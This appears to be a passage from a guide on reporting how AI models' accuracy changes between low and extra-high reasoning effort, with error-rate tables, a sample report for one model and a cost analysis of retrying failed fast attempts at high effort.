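A full speed-accuracy curve lets a developer estimate the error rate at reasoning lengths that nobody tested. It is best for developers who plan to cut a model off after a fixed number of tokens. The curve is difficult to draw for closed models, because an evaluator can't cut short a trace that the provider hides. Even with a curve, the evaluator still has to run the low effort setting directly.

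Carlon and colleagues recommend reporting four results separately:

- how often the model finishes by the deadline with a correct answer
- how accurate its answer is when something stops it
- how two settings compare on runs that neither has finished
- how much probability the model gives the correct answer

Accuracy that counts forced answers can differ a good deal from the share of questions a model finishes and answers correctly. Telling Qwen3-14B to be concise raised its accuracy at 512 tokens by 3.8 points, counting forced answers, but raised the share it had finished and answered correctly from 18.2% to 31.9%. A service that shows nothing until the model has finished would get the larger benefit.

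A table of error rates by task and setting shows where the fast mode loses accuracy. This one covers two sizes of GPT-5.6 and is calculated from Sun and colleagues' accuracy figures.

| Test | Luna, low | Luna, extra high | Sol, low | Sol, extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 24.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 18.2% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 6.9% |
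| Terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 50.6% | 29.2% | 23.6% | 18.0% |
| Software repair, corrected version | 52.3% | 43.2% | 40.9% | 40.9% |

A single error rate could not show that someone using Luna for mathematics has a strong reason to avoid low effort, while someone using Sol for science questions has a much weaker one.

However, dividing a test into categories leaves fewer questions in each. With only 44 repair tasks, the intervals extend about 14 points on either side of the estimate, so Luna's nine-point improvement on them could be due to chance. Better statistical methods can help a little. In a study of 22 models on three benchmarks, NIST found that a method that models the difficulty of each question measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods.

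The table is the best of the three for most readers. The overall fast-mode error rate can go at the top for people who want one number. Two settings and four or five kinds of task are enough to show large differences without making the test too expensive. A curve is worth adding when the evaluator can cut reasoning traces short and expects developers to impose token limits.

### An example for one model

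The results of Kelly and colleagues are detailed enough to fill in most of a report on GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6.2 Astra, from OpenAI |
| Date | November 2026 (publication) |
| Setting | Low effort, compared with extra high |
| Other conditions | Single prompts, no tools, no system prompt, default sampling |
| Test | 544 prompts that most people find easy, in 136 families of four, with six runs per prompt |
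| Average reasoning tokens | 14 (extra high: 204) |
| Error rate on one attempt | 5.1%, 95% interval 3.2% to 7.0% (extra high: 2.2%, 0.7% to 3.7%) |
| Consistency | All four of four attempts correct: 90.7% (extra high: 97.5%). At least one correct: 97.9% at both settings |
| Weakest tasks | Maths and symbols: family pass^4 of 57.2% (extra high: 98.3%). Space and position: 72.3% (90.1%) |
| Tasks with no measured loss | Reasoning and language: 88.9% at both settings, but only 18 families |
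| Grading | Gemini 3.1 Pro, using reference answers |
| Not measured | Effort levels in between, work with tools, long jobs, calibration, harmful requests |

The report should also state that Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that earlier models had answered incorrectly. Most of the prompts with pictures use images generated by Gemini, which may differ from users' photographs.

Some entries would need information missing from the published results. Evaluators should report the date they ran the model, since a provider can change a model without renaming it. They should also report the share of answers that contain any reasoning, which would help explain the average of 14 tokens. Finally, they should compare the two settings question by question, because developers need this to decide what to do when the fast mode fails.

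### Using the report to plan retries

A developer who can check answers does not have to choose one setting for everything. Sun and colleagues tested a policy that starts at the lowest effort and retries at the highest only if a check finds that the first attempt failed. They worked out the results from runs they had already made, assumed a perfect check and charged for both attempts. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was 88.6% with this policy, against 83.0% when it always used extra-high effort, and the cost fell by 17.4%. (These percentages fit a comparison on 88 of the 89 tasks, which would explain why the 83.0% differs slightly from the figure in the earlier table.)

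A real check will miss some errors. Suppose the fast mode has an error rate of e, the check misses a share m of its errors, and the slow mode fails on a share h of the tasks that it retries. If the check never rejects a correct answer, then

expected error rate = e × (m + (1 - m) × h)

expected cost = fast attempt + check + e × (1 - m) × slow retry

The first formula adds the errors the check misses to those it catches but the slow mode can't fix. The second counts a fast attempt and a check for every task, and a retry only for tasks with a detected error. Both formulas assume that the check is equally likely to miss errors the slow mode could fix and errors it couldn't.

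The results for GPT-5.6 Sol imply that e is about 23% and h about 50%. To estimate the costs, suppose the check is free and a low-effort run costs 40% as much as an extra-high one, which was roughly the ratio on tasks that Sol solved at every effort level.

| Share of errors the check misses | Error rate of the policy | Cost, compared with always using extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.4% | 83% |
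| 20% | 13.6% | 74% |
| 50% | 17.0% | 61% |
| 100% | 22.7% | 40% |

Always using extra-high effort gives an error rate of 17.0%, so the policy is more accurate only if the check catches more than half of the errors. A worse check also makes the policy cheaper, because fewer failures trigger a retry, so a developer who tracked only cost might mistake a worse check for an improvement.

False alarms have a smaller effect here. If the check also rejected 10% of correct answers, the policy would retry about another 8% of the tasks. Extra-high effort failed on roughly 7% of the tasks that low effort solved, so these retries would add about 0.6 percentage points to the error rate.

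Retries cost more than an average slow run because the fast mode tends to fail on hard tasks. Under the same assumption about low-effort costs, each of Sol's retries cost nearly twice as much as its average extra-high run. A developer who used that average to estimate the cost of retries would have predicted a saving of about 37%, twice the actual saving.

The policy saves money only if the fast mode succeeds often enough. On Terminal-Bench, the policy raised the success rate of all eight models but raised the cost for four of them. GPT-5.6 Luna, which fails about half of these tasks at low effort, cost 8.2% more, and DeepSeek V4 Flash cost 88.3% more. Part of the gain in success rate comes from having two attempts instead of one.

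Sun and colleagues asked models to choose their own effort level from the task description, and the choices had no consistent advantage over picking levels at random. A developer without a check therefore may not be able to rely on the model to choose the right level.

The policy helps less when the slow mode rarely fails. In the example report for GPT-6.2 Astra, e is 5.1%, and a perfect check would reduce the policy's error rate to 2.2% or less. If the check missed half of the errors, the rate would be between 2.6% and 3.7%, which is worse than using extra-high effort every time. The range is wide because the two published error rates do not determine h. Evaluators can supply h by reporting how many of the fast mode's errors the slow mode corrects on the same questions.
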